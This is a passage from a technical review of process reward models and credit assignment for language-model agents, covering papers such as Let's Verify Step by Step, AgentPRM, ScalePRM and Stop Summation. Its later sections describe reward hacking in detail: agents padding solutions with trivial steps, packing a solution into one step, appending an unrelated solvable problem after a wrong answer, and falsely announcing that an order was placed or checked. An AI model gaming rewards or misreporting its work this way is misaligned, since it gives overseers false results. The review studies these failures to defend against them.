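The reward models for summaries and replies were trained on human comparisons, while a sentiment classifier scored the reviews. For helpful replies, splitting the score equally among tokens accounts for most of the gain that Chan and colleagues report, so giving some reward earlier seems to have helped more than identifying which tokens deserved it. Cao and colleagues found that equal splitting made results worse on the same dataset. The findings may differ because Cao and colleagues measured scores after training, while Chan and colleagues averaged them over the course of training.

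Shapley values are harder to apply to agents than to single replies. A reward model can score a reply with a phrase missing, but a shopping agent can't replay an episode without the search and still make the purchase, because it needed the search to reach the product. Cao and colleagues also note that the method doesn't suit checks of only the final answer.

### Does attention measure contribution?

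Neither attention nor surprise uses the episode score, and either can be high for a step that doesn't affect the result. If a shop switches to another language, predicting every later page depends on that fact, so the world model may attend heavily to that step even if the agent reads both languages equally well. An unexpected advertisement is surprising because it is hard to predict, but it may not affect the result either.

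Attention in a reward model is at least connected to the score, but it shows where the network gathers information, not what raised or lowered the score. In a film review shown by Cao and colleagues, attention assigned much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the important words before it. Their method gave negative rewards to parts of the phrase "disturbing to sit through". This is a single example that they chose themselves.

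Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *RREDCoT*, a paper from the group behind RUDDER. They distinguish what contributed to a model's text from what contributed to its reward. On reasoning problems, they directly estimated the value of each part of a solution by restarting from that point many times and checking the answers, then compared several scoring methods with this estimate. Two common measures of influence on the text, one based on deleting parts and one on gradients, agreed closely with each other. But their own method, which measures how much each part raises the model's probability of producing a known correct solution, matched the direct estimate best. They suspect that attention has the same problem as the other measures of influence, but didn't test it.

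They also used these changes to weight the GRPO update for a 4-billion-parameter model. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the results were:

| Problems | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |

The gains over GRPO are small and inconsistent, and training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. Ielanskyi and colleagues require the shares to add up to 1 so that the best policy stays the same. In this run, however, they divided the changes by the sum of their absolute values, so the shares add up to 1 only if no change is negative. The method also needs a correct solution to compare with, and few agent tasks come with one.

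A step can change the predicted score without causing the outcome. Suppose the shopping agent checks whether the coat is in stock and finds that it has sold out. The prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.1, so the check receives a reward of −0.6, although it only revealed the problem. If the predictions are accurate, the rewards for checking average out to zero over many episodes. In a small sample they may not, and the agent may learn to stop checking.

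### When the score itself is wrong

Redistribution preserves the episode score, including its errors. Suppose raters tend to prefer episodes in which the agent says it has double-checked the order, whether or not it has. The score model learns this preference, so its prediction rises when the agent makes the claim, and the agent is rewarded for that sentence. With a single score at the end, the agent would have needed many episodes to discover that the claim raises its score. The guarantee that redistribution preserves the best policy doesn't prevent this, because that policy is the best one for the score the agent is given, even if its designers wanted a different score.

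Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better optimisation could make reward hacking worse. They saw no sign of this in their experiments but did not study it fully. Cao and colleagues report that their model earned more reward than an ordinarily trained model that had changed by the same amount from the original, and they take this as a sign of genuine improvement. But this reward comes from the same reward model that the agent might be exploiting. For summaries, that reward model agreed with people on only about 74% of new comparisons.

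Judgements from other language models are more independent evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61% of the time. In an automated comparison of helpful replies, the judge preferred those from the attention method to those from ordinary training 69% of the time. Neither paper includes a human comparison of the final outputs.

Random errors are less of a problem than a preference raters share, such as one for confident announcements, because random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons. When Verma and Metcalf reversed 20% of the program's labels on a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR still did better than PEBBLE did with perfect labels.

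## Judging the steps themselves: process supervision

Process supervision starts with a label for each step, whereas the methods so far work out step rewards from a judgement of an episode or a segment. A *process reward model* (PRM) usually learns to predict these step labels so that it can score unlabelled steps.

### Labels from people

Researchers first tested step labels on mathematics problems, where a step is a line of working. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used primary-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a language model's solution, and marked the first major mistake in the model's solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data because the problem was ambiguous or the annotator often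 disagreed with the others, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

They compared a PRM trained on these labels with an *outcome reward model*, which learns to predict at each step whether the final answer will be right. Each model helped choose among 96 solutions per problem. The chosen answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the PRM and 14.8% with the outcome model. Among chosen solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step with the PRM and 4.4% with the outcome model. The step labels made little difference here, perhaps partly because the PRM started from the outcome model's parameters and had few labels to learn from.

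How the solver was trained mattered more. After training only on final answers, 12.4% of its right answers contained a wrong step, compared with 3.7% if it had first imitated human-written solutions. Raters also disagreed about what counts as a mistake. The 12.4% is an average, which falls to 2.1% if two raters must both object and rises to 22.8% if one objection is enough.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder competition problems and far more labels, with 800,000 across 75,000 solutions. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The process reward model trained only on the labels up to the first wrong step, partly because finding that step takes a person about as much work as deciding whether the whole solution is right.

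The PRM's score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, which is the product of the probabilities for the individual steps. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of 60%. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem gave correct answers to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

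The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. Step labels did better than outcome labels at every dataset size. However, the large PRM supplied the labels in this test, because human labels would have cost too much. All of these experiments used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver.

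Lightman and colleagues also saved labelling time by showing annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. In the tests with smaller models, this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

### Labels from repeated continuations

*Monte Carlo* labels need no human judgement if a program can check the result. A model finishes the task several times from the state after a step, and the fraction of attempts that succeed estimates the step's *Q-value*, which is the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following the policy. In the shopping example, the Q-value is 0.8 for inspecting after the search and 0.2 for buying immediately.

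There are two common ways to turn the count into a label. A *soft* label is the share of continuations that succeed. With eight continuations, its standard error can be as large as 18 percentage points. A *hard* label marks the step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. If each continuation after buying at once fails 80% of the time, that step still has an 83% chance of being marked correct, because all eight fail only 0.8⁸, or 17%, of the time. Hard labels therefore mostly flag as wrong the steps that make success nearly impossible, and miss many that only make it less likely.

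Labelling a long episode this way takes a lot of computation. Eight continuations from every step of a 50-step episode add about 9,800 steps if each runs to step 50, which is as much work as 196 complete episodes.

The labels also carry little information when the agent almost never succeeds, because nearly every continuation fails whichever step it starts from. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is early in training. On several long tasks, 96.5% of a small model's attempts failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success. Yet human annotators and a model judge found a useful signal, such as validity or measurable progress, in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts.

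### Labels from a model acting as judge

A judge model can read the task and the episode and label every step in one pass. This takes much less compute than running hundreds of continuations, and it doesn't need any successful attempts.

A language model judging steps typically errs by missing mistakes. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports results on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. On the hardest problems, the open model Qwen2.5-72B correctly accepted 91% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 37% of the flawed ones. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 92% and 75%. Both models date from 2024, so current judges probably miss fewer errors.

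Some methods avoid calling a judge at every step. In *TRCA*, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task before training begins. The checklist covers useful information the agent might find, operations it has to complete and invalid actions. The method checks the visible effect of each step against this list. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each operation against its declared input and output types. This check needs no step labels, but it would accept a valid order for the wrong coat.

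An agent can also judge its own steps. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to the reward, a neutral one adds nothing and a negative one subtracts 0.1. A success check provides the main reward. The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

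| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 86.7% | 71.9% |
| GRPO with written assessments | 91.4% | 77.3% |
| GRPO with assessments that also earn rewards | 96.9% | 78.1% |

On WebShop, most of the gain came from writing the assessments rather than from rewarding them. The method adds all the step rewards to the episode score before computing the advantage, so every step in an episode still gets the same credit. Wang and colleagues phase out the extra reward before training ends because it could otherwise change which policy is best.

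### Comparing the three sources

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label. The Monte Carlo and judge labels covered the same solutions, and the human labels came from Lightman and colleagues. In the table, the error-finding score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy at locating the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at accepting sound ones. The last column shows how often the PRM chose a right answer from eight solutions.

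| Labels | Training samples | Finding errors, easy problems | Finding errors, hardest problems | Finding errors, average of four sets | Right answer from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Monte Carlo labels worked best on easy problems and worst on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the labels' dependence on the model that finishes the solutions. That model may reach the right answer despite a wrong step, by correcting the mistake or making another that cancels it. It may also fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is too hard. The label therefore partly measures the model's skill rather than the quality of the step.

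They improved the labels by keeping only solutions where the continuations and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. This removed about 60% of the data, but the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

The ranking reverses in the last column, where Monte Carlo labels did best and human labels worst. But the differences are small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. A PRM can choose right answers without being good at finding errors, since some right answers follow from flawed working. Zhang and colleagues found that such answers become more common as problems get harder.

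### A correct step or a useful one?

The labels differ partly because people and judges in the mathematics experiments decided whether a step was correct, while continuations measure the chance of success after it.

For an agent, these questions can have very different answers. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of clicking the wrong link on a website, a mistake the agent can undo with the back button and lose almost nothing. In another example from the paper, an agent has to log in before it can post a comment. Going to the login page takes it away from the comment box, but the task is impossible without that step. In the shopping example, the second inspection is a reasonable action, but it adds nothing if the agent has already found the right coat.

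Training an agent to succeed requires answers to the second question, because an advantage is a difference in expected return. The poor results of Monte Carlo labels on ProcessBench are therefore not a strong reason to avoid them for agents. If the agent can usually recover from a mistake, the penalty for it should be small.

A step's correctness still matters when the success check doesn't cover everything people care about. An agent might buy the right coat after inventing a delivery date for the customer. The continuations would still count as successes, but a person reading the steps could object to the invented date.

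### Two systems called AgentPRM

Two research groups independently gave the name AgentPRM to systems that apply process rewards to agents. Both systems estimate the chance of success, using results from the environment rather than human comparisons.

The version in Choudhury (2025), *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trains a PRM and a policy in alternation:

1. The agent makes at least 10,000 attempts, with several at each task, and the environment reports which ones succeed.
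2. Each action in each state gets a label equal to the average discounted return of the attempts that contain it.
3. The PRM learns to predict these labels.
4. The agent proposes alternative actions in the recorded states, the PRM ranks them, and the agent trains on the rankings with a form of DPO. A penalty keeps it close to the policy that produced the data.

This procedure relies on different attempts happening to reach the same state, so it doesn't need to restart the task in the middle. If only one attempt reaches a state, the label for the next action is that attempt's result.

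On unseen ALFWorld tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 64.9% of the time before this training, and 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after successive rounds. Using the last PRM to select from 16 proposed actions at every turn raised the success rate to 91.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that had no training on the tasks, reached 76.1%. Over longer training, however, the PRM's scores could keep rising while the success rate fell.

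Choudhury also trained the PRM on pairs of actions from the same state, using the Bradley–Terry model to predict which had the higher Q-value. This worked about as well as predicting the Q-values directly, even though it could only use states that several attempts had visited. The pairs came from success rates, but the same loss could be applied to a person's choice between two actions.

The AgentPRM of Xi and colleagues learns two things about a step. *Promise* is its Q-value, and *progress* is how much the step changes the chance of success. When every action has only one possible result and the only reward comes at the end, progress is the difference between successive Q-values. The training loss penalises errors in both:

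$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_t - \hat Q_t\right)^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left((M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\right)^2\right]$$

*M*ₜ is the PRM's output for step *t*, and Q̂ₜ is the label. If the labels for two successive steps are 0.5 and 0.7 and the PRM outputs 0.6 for both, each output is off by only 0.1, but the predicted progress is 0 instead of 0.2. The second term directly penalises this error in predicted progress.

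Xi and colleagues use *temporal-difference* labels to avoid running continuations from every step. These labels combine the PRM's current predictions for later steps with the actual result of the attempt. They can be computed from complete attempts alone, but errors in the PRM's predictions can enter its own labels. On WebShop, temporal-difference labels gave a success rate of 76.0%, compared with 70.5% for Monte Carlo labels, which took 1.9 times as many tokens.

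The main tests used the PRM to guide a search. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, and the search kept those the PRM scored highest. The table compares results for 3-billion-parameter models at the widest search setting, which kept eight candidates and expanded each in eight ways. The value model learned only Q-values, derived from the results of whole attempts. Scores are success rates for WebShop and TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and average reward out of 100 for BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks.

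| Reward model | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Value model | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The lead on WebShop is large, but each environment has only about a hundred test tasks, so a gap of five points could be chance. The BabyAI results and the comparison of labelling methods are therefore inconclusive. Removing the progress term reduced performance, which supports learning both quantities. Xi and colleagues also used the PRM to train agents on BabyAI and TextCraft, where it gave steadier improvement than the other reward models.

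### Why advantages add up and Q-values don't

Within one state, Q-values and advantages rank the actions identically, because they differ only by the value of the state. A PRM that ranks alternatives in the same state, as Choudhury's does, can therefore use either. The choice matters when an agent treats the scores as rewards and maximises their sum over an episode.

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy μ, however poor, are valid rewards for this purpose. The proof uses a standard result called the *performance difference lemma*. If another policy π collects the advantages of μ, its expected total is:

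$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\right] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

*J* is the true expected return. The sum telescopes, so the intermediate values of μ cancel and only the starting value *J*(μ) remains. Since *J*(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest true return.

Q-values have no such guarantee. The proof by Jia and colleagues uses an example, retold here as a shopping task. The agent first opens either the full product page or a quick-order page, then either checks the size or guesses it. The policy that supplies the labels always opens the full page and always guesses, so it gets a return of 0.

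| Choices | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full page, check | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Full page, guess | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Quick order, check | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Quick order, guess | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

Checking the size on the full page is best, but summing the Q-values makes the quick order look better. The sum counts the quick order's expected result twice, once when the agent opens the page and again when it acts there. The advantage at the second step counts only the improvement over what the agent could already expect, so the summed advantages match the true returns.

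Double counting gets worse in longer episodes. If the chance of success stays at 80% no matter how many product pages the agent opens, opening ten more adds 8 to the total reward under Q-values and 0 under advantages.

The agent has to consider the whole episode, because choosing the action with the higher advantage at each step would lead it to the quick-order page. The labels were computed on the assumption that it will guess afterwards. Once the agent has learned to check the size, new labels give the full page a Q-value of 1 and the quick-order page 2/3, which ranks them correctly. This is a good reason to relabel after each round, as Choudhury does.

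The theorem also covers advantages that are only approximately right. If the PRM's mean squared error is ε and the agent finds the best policy under the PRM's rewards, its loss of true return is at most:

$$2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$$

*H* is the number of steps, and *C* measures how well the data used to assess the PRM cover the situations any policy could reach. With 50 steps, a *C* of 4 and a typical error of 0.01 per step, the bound is 2, which is more than the whole reward for a success. The guarantee is therefore useless in this case, though actual losses may be much smaller.

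Some choices of μ are more useful for training than others. If μ fails no matter what the agent did before, its advantages are zero until the agent takes an action that secures success by itself, so the agent gets no more guidance than the final result would give.

With labels from 10,000 attempts, Choudhury found that ordinary Q-value training was unstable, with success falling from 64% to 32% before recovering. When Choudhury instead gave equal weight to the current policy's Q-value and the advantage of a reference policy that succeeded 65% of the time, success rose steadily to 82%. But the reference policy's advantage was estimated from many more attempts, so better data may explain much of the gain.

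### When a step's effect can be measured

The survey by Zhang defines the effect of a step as the difference between the results of two actions taken from the same situation:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \text{same state, action } a\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \text{same state, action } a'\right]$$

A step's effect depends on the alternative, *a′*, so the alternative has to be specified. Inspecting raises the chance of success by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 compared with buying at once, but by only 0.3 compared with the agent's usual behaviour. The second figure is the advantage. The effect also depends on how the agent behaves afterwards and how the result is scored.

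Zhang's first proposition is that restoring the state makes it possible to measure this difference without bias. The experimenter saves the state before the step, tries one action, restores the state and tries the other. Both branches must use the same later policy, time limit and scoring rule. The average difference over many such pairs is then an unbiased estimate, although it may be noisy. In the shopping example, with independent runs, the standard error is 0.2 for eight pairs and 0.06 for 100.

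Restoring the state means giving the agent the same text and also resetting the shop's stock and the basket's contents. Even the language model may have internal state that the text doesn't reproduce exactly. Zhang recommends repeating branches that should be identical and measuring how much their results differ, which shows how much noise comes from imperfect restoration. Restoration is feasible for a simulated shop or a copy of a software project, but not after the agent has sent a message to a real customer.

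The second proposition shows how relying on text logs alone can go wrong. Suppose a checkout page displays a red or blue symbol with equal probability. The agent sees the symbol, but the log doesn't record it. The agent always pays by card when the symbol is red and by voucher when it is blue, and every purchase succeeds. The log therefore shows equal numbers of card and voucher payments, all successful.

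Two different shops could have produced this log:

| Symbol | Shop 1: card | Shop 1: voucher | Shop 2: card | Shop 2: voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| Blue | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Success rate over both symbols | 100% | 50% | 100% − 50% = 50% | 100% |

Choosing the card instead of the voucher raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points in shop 1 and lowers it by the same amount in shop 2. More entries of the same kind would not show which shop produced the log, so the data cannot determine even whether choosing the card helps or hurts.

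Logs can be enough, but only if they record everything that influences both the agent's choice and the result, and the agent sometimes takes each action in the same situation. Otherwise, a judge reading the log has to rely on outside knowledge, such as how shops usually handle payments. That knowledge may be good, but Zhang treats judge and PRM scores as stand-ins for a step's effect until someone has checked them against suitable continuations or experiments.

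### Using comparisons of whole episodes

When no program can check whether a continuation succeeded, people can judge continuations by comparing whole episodes. The experimenter restores a state, lets the agent finish the task after each of two actions, and shows a rater the two completed episodes. Both episodes share the same beginning, so the experimenter can learn from the rater's choices over many such pairs which action tends to lead to better episodes. In the shopping example, a rater who always prefers success to failure and picks at random between equal results would choose the branch with the inspection 80% of the time.

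Having people make every comparison would be far too slow, since eight comparisons at each of 50 steps add up to 400 for a single episode. A faster method is to fit an episode score to a moderate number of human comparisons and then use that score to rate the continuations. The average score of the continuations after an action gives its Q-value, and subtracting the average for the agent's usual behaviour gives its advantage.

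Averaging scores can also be safer than counting wins. Buying from the unknown seller won most comparisons despite its poor average score, and averaging would rank it correctly if the score model had learned how bad the losses were. But if the score model gives higher scores to episodes in which the agent only claims to have checked its work, the step labels computed from the continuations will contain the same error.

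Human comparisons can also calibrate a judge. Suppose a judge marks each step as helpful, neutral or harmful. An algorithm can then fit a point value for each mark so that the episode totals predict which episodes people prefer. This involves far fewer values than fitting a separate reward for every possible action, so it should need fewer comparisons. However, a judge that marks the wrong steps can still produce the right totals. Running the agent onward from a sample of restored states would expose such errors.

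The selection method of Lightman and colleagues suggests having people check individual steps first in pairs of episodes where the judge gives one a much higher total but people consistently prefer the other. In those pairs, the judge has probably misjudged at least one step or given some marks the wrong number of points.

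## How agents exploit rewards for intermediate steps

A judge that mislabels a few steps does little harm when it only ranks finished episodes, but it does more harm when an agent trains on its labels. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that scores highly by mistake. This can happen without the agent recognising the mistake, because it tries many variations and the updates favour the ones that happen to score well.

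Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe an early case in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point and collected reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer. If the penalty for each metre away had equalled the reward for each metre closer, the rewards over a full circle would have added up to zero, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

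### One exploit under different rewards

Suppose the shopping agent searches, inspects fifty coats and never buys one. The table compares this episode with episode A, in which the agent inspects two products and buys the right coat. Suppose also that a judge marks every search, every inspection and the right purchase as sensible, and that the predicted chance of success starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 after the first inspection and stays there until the agent buys something.

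| Reward | Episode A | Fifty inspections, no purchase | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward of 1 per inspection, summed | 2 | 50 | Any overvalued action pays every time |
| Judge's 1 per sensible step, summed | 4 | 51 | Harmless extra steps pay |
| Judge's scores, averaged | 1 | 1 | No reason to finish, and padding hides mistakes |
| Judge's scores, lowest one only | 1 | 1 | No reason to finish, and doing little is safest |
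| Changes in predicted success, without a final correction | 0.45 | 0.2 | Endings that only look successful |
| Changes in predicted success, corrected to the final score | 0.5 | −0.5 | Errors in the final score |
| 1 for success plus 0.1 per sensible step, paid only on success | 1.4 | 0 | Padded successes, and no signal from failures |

Like the bicycle reward, the two summed rewards fail because the agent gets more reward each time it repeats an action. Errors in a learned advantage can create loops that work the same way. Adding a reward for success doesn't remove the problem. Suppose buying the right coat earns 10, each inspection earns 1, and the agent can take at most 100 steps. Episode A earns 12, but an agent that searches, inspects 98 times and buys the right coat on its last step earns 108.

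The total of 51 is a worst case. A judge that reads the whole history would probably stop rating inspections as sensible after the first few. The agent would then need extra steps that look useful in context, but these are not hard to find. For example, it could check a delivery policy or compare two sizes.

Averaging the step scores removes the direct reward for length, but an agent that has made a mistake can still raise its average by adding harmless steps. If harmless steps score 1 and bad steps score 0, one bad step in four gives an average of 0.75, and one in fifty gives 0.98. Scoring the episode by its lowest step prevents this, because extra steps can't raise the minimum. However, each further step can lower it, so an agent that searches and then stops scores as well as one that goes on to buy the right coat.

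Under prediction changes, the fifty inspections earn no more than one inspection does. Even the 0.2 depends on an outdated prediction. If the predictor keeps training on the agent's new episodes, its prediction will fall as the agent stops buying coats. That leaves the score at the end of the episode. With a success check, the final correction cancels whatever the agent earned on the way to a failure. When the final score comes from a model trained on human comparisons, the correction is only as accurate as that model. Suppose the agent inspects fifty coats and then announces that it has ordered the best one, and the model gives this episode 0.9. The agent earns 0.4 without buying anything, almost as much as in episode A, because any error in the final score is added in full to its reward.

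If steps are rewarded only when the episode succeeds, the fifty inspections earn no reward unless a purchase follows. But if the agent then buys the right coat, it has taken 52 sensible steps and gets a reward of 6.2, more than four times the reward for episode A. The step rewards therefore also need a cap or a penalty for each step.

### Padding, merging and appending steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, observed several such exploits while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Their process reward model explains and marks each step of a solution, then judges the answer. Its training labels came from another language model, which checked each solution 16 times without seeing the right answer. The majority view of each step became its label. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves, and the majority labels matched theirs on 89% of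 them.

One of their rewards combines the share of steps marked correct with the verdict on the answer:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here *k* of the *n* steps are correct, and *y* is 1 if the reward model accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The agent decides how to divide its solution into steps, so it controls *n*. Both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily during training. After 80 training updates, the agent solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps. After 270 updates, it used 39 steps for the same problem, including separate steps for remarks like pointing out that a symbol stands for a number. The researchers tried four ways of using this reward model, and this one gave the lowest test accuracy.

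GRPO magnifies the small reward gain from padding. Suppose two attempts both fail and both contain two wrong steps, but one has 19 steps and the other has 39. Their rewards are 0.358 and 0.379. If they form a group, GRPO gives the short attempt an advantage of −1 and the long one +1, the same difference as between a success and a failure. When every attempt in a group gets the same verdict, the share of correct steps alone determines the update.

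Rahman and colleagues also tried keeping the episode's advantage only for steps whose mark agrees with the verdict, so that correct steps in a failed solution are not penalised. This led to even more padding, because the reward model missed more errors in long solutions, and a failed solution with no step marked wrong receives no penalty. They fixed this by penalising extra steps. This scheme had the best accuracy of the four, averaging 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when only the verdict counted and 38% for training on the true answers. Step judgements can therefore help even when an agent can exploit them.

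Another scheme led to the opposite behaviour, with the agent packing its whole solution into a single step. Each correct step earned 1/*K* in a solution of *K* steps, so a fully correct solution earned 1 in total, however the agent divided it. The trouble came from comparing each step with the average step in the group. Suppose one correct solution has a single step and another has ten:

- The eleven steps earn 2 in total, so the average is 0.18.
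- The single step earns 1, which is 0.82 above the average.
- Each of the ten steps earns 0.1, which is 0.08 below it. A step's advantage also includes those of all later steps, so the first of the ten ends up 0.82 below.

After rescaling, the step in the one-step solution has an advantage of +3.2 and the first step in the ten-step solution has −3.2, although both solutions are entirely correct. A language-model agent has less freedom to merge its steps, because the environment usually determines where a turn ends, but an agent that can write scripts could still fit many actions into one turn.

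In the third exploit, the agent answered the problem incorrectly and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case it gave 2.5 as the answer to a question whose answer is 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½. The reward model gave the whole text a perfect score. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. Training with a reward model that judged only the final answer also collapsed, but later, after about 400 updates. The researchers stopped the exploit by requiring exactly one answer and nothing after it. Learned judges in general are vulnerable to this failure, including those that judge only the outcome.

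### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding up the scores is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Their reward model learned from the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. They propose giving each step the lowest score that occurs from that step onward. If *w* is the worst step of an episode with *n* steps, the return credited to step *t* is:

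$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The lowest-score rule gives the worst step's score to that step and to every step before it, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get nothing. In shopping episode B, suppose the reward model gives the search 0.9 and the wrong purchase −0.8. If the scores are added, the search is credited with 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, while the lowest-score rule gives both steps −0.8. If the agent also inspects ten products before buying the wrong coat, and each inspection scores 0.9, the search's credit rises to 9.1 under addition but stays at −0.8 under the lowest-score rule.

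In practice the method replaces each score with a weighted one, after which the usual code for adding up rewards still works:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With a small *T*, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues set *T* to 0.1.

They show the difference on a solution with three preparation steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Adding up the scores gives the preparation steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every calculation step a negative credit. An agent can therefore earn more by preparing and never calculating, much as the shopping agent can by inspecting and never buying. Under the lowest-score rule, every step gets a small negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the largest penalty.

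The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The trained results come from the best saved version of each model, except for the figure for summed scores, which is approximate.

| Training | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | about 30% after 80 updates |
| Answer check only | 48.3% |
| Step scores, lowest | 49.3% |
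| Step scores, lowest, plus an answer check on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training on summed scores collapsed after 25 updates, even when the answer check was added. With the lowest-score rule, training stayed stable for much longer and reached the accuracy of answer checks in about 30% as many updates. Nearly all of the combined method's advantage over the answer check comes from one benchmark of 40 problems, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%, so its lead is less certain than it looks.

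Without any answer checks, the lowest-score rule delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. After 270 updates, the reward kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply, and the same happened in every run that relied on the reward model alone. The agent had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. The lowest-score rule favors such replies because a solution with no real steps has no bad step to lower its score.

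When Cheng and colleagues compared each step with the average step in other attempts, the agent also packed a solution into one very long step. The same arithmetic produced single-step solutions in *ScalePRM*. Cheng and colleagues removed the incentive by comparing tokens instead of steps and dividing by a fixed maximum length.

Checking the final answer didn't fully prevent agents from exploiting process rewards. In a run with doubled process rewards, the agent began producing long, repetitive solutions that still passed the check. Training collapsed within five updates after these solutions first appeared. Adding a filter that counted them as wrong didn't help much, because the agent found forms of repetition that the filter missed.

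### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

The best-known decision against process rewards was made by the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the decisions behind the model, lists their reasons. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. They also said that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining it complicates the whole system. They tried process rewards only early in the project, so they were not judging every later design.

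*DeepSeek-R1* also raises the concern that models can exploit learned rewards for whole answers. The first stage, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, used programmed checks of accuracy and format instead of a neural reward model. Later training included a learned reward for helpfulness, and the paper reports that the model exploited it and that performance on complex reasoning suffered.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome reward models as the most resistant to reward hacking and process reward models as more prone to rewarding length. It attributes the resistance to outcome rewards being based on checks against the truth. This is correct for a program that compares answers, but not for a learned model that judges answers by reading them, as the appended problems in *ScalePRM* show. The method used to check correctness matters at least as much as whether the reward applies to a step or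 an episode.

The word "inevitably" fits the runs by Cheng and colleagues that relied on a fixed reward model alone, but it is too strong for systems that keep correcting the reward model. PRIME, for example, updates its token rewards with fresh success checks throughout training. Doing the same for tasks that only people can judge would require a steady supply of new human comparisons, which cost far more.

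### Paying for steps only after a success

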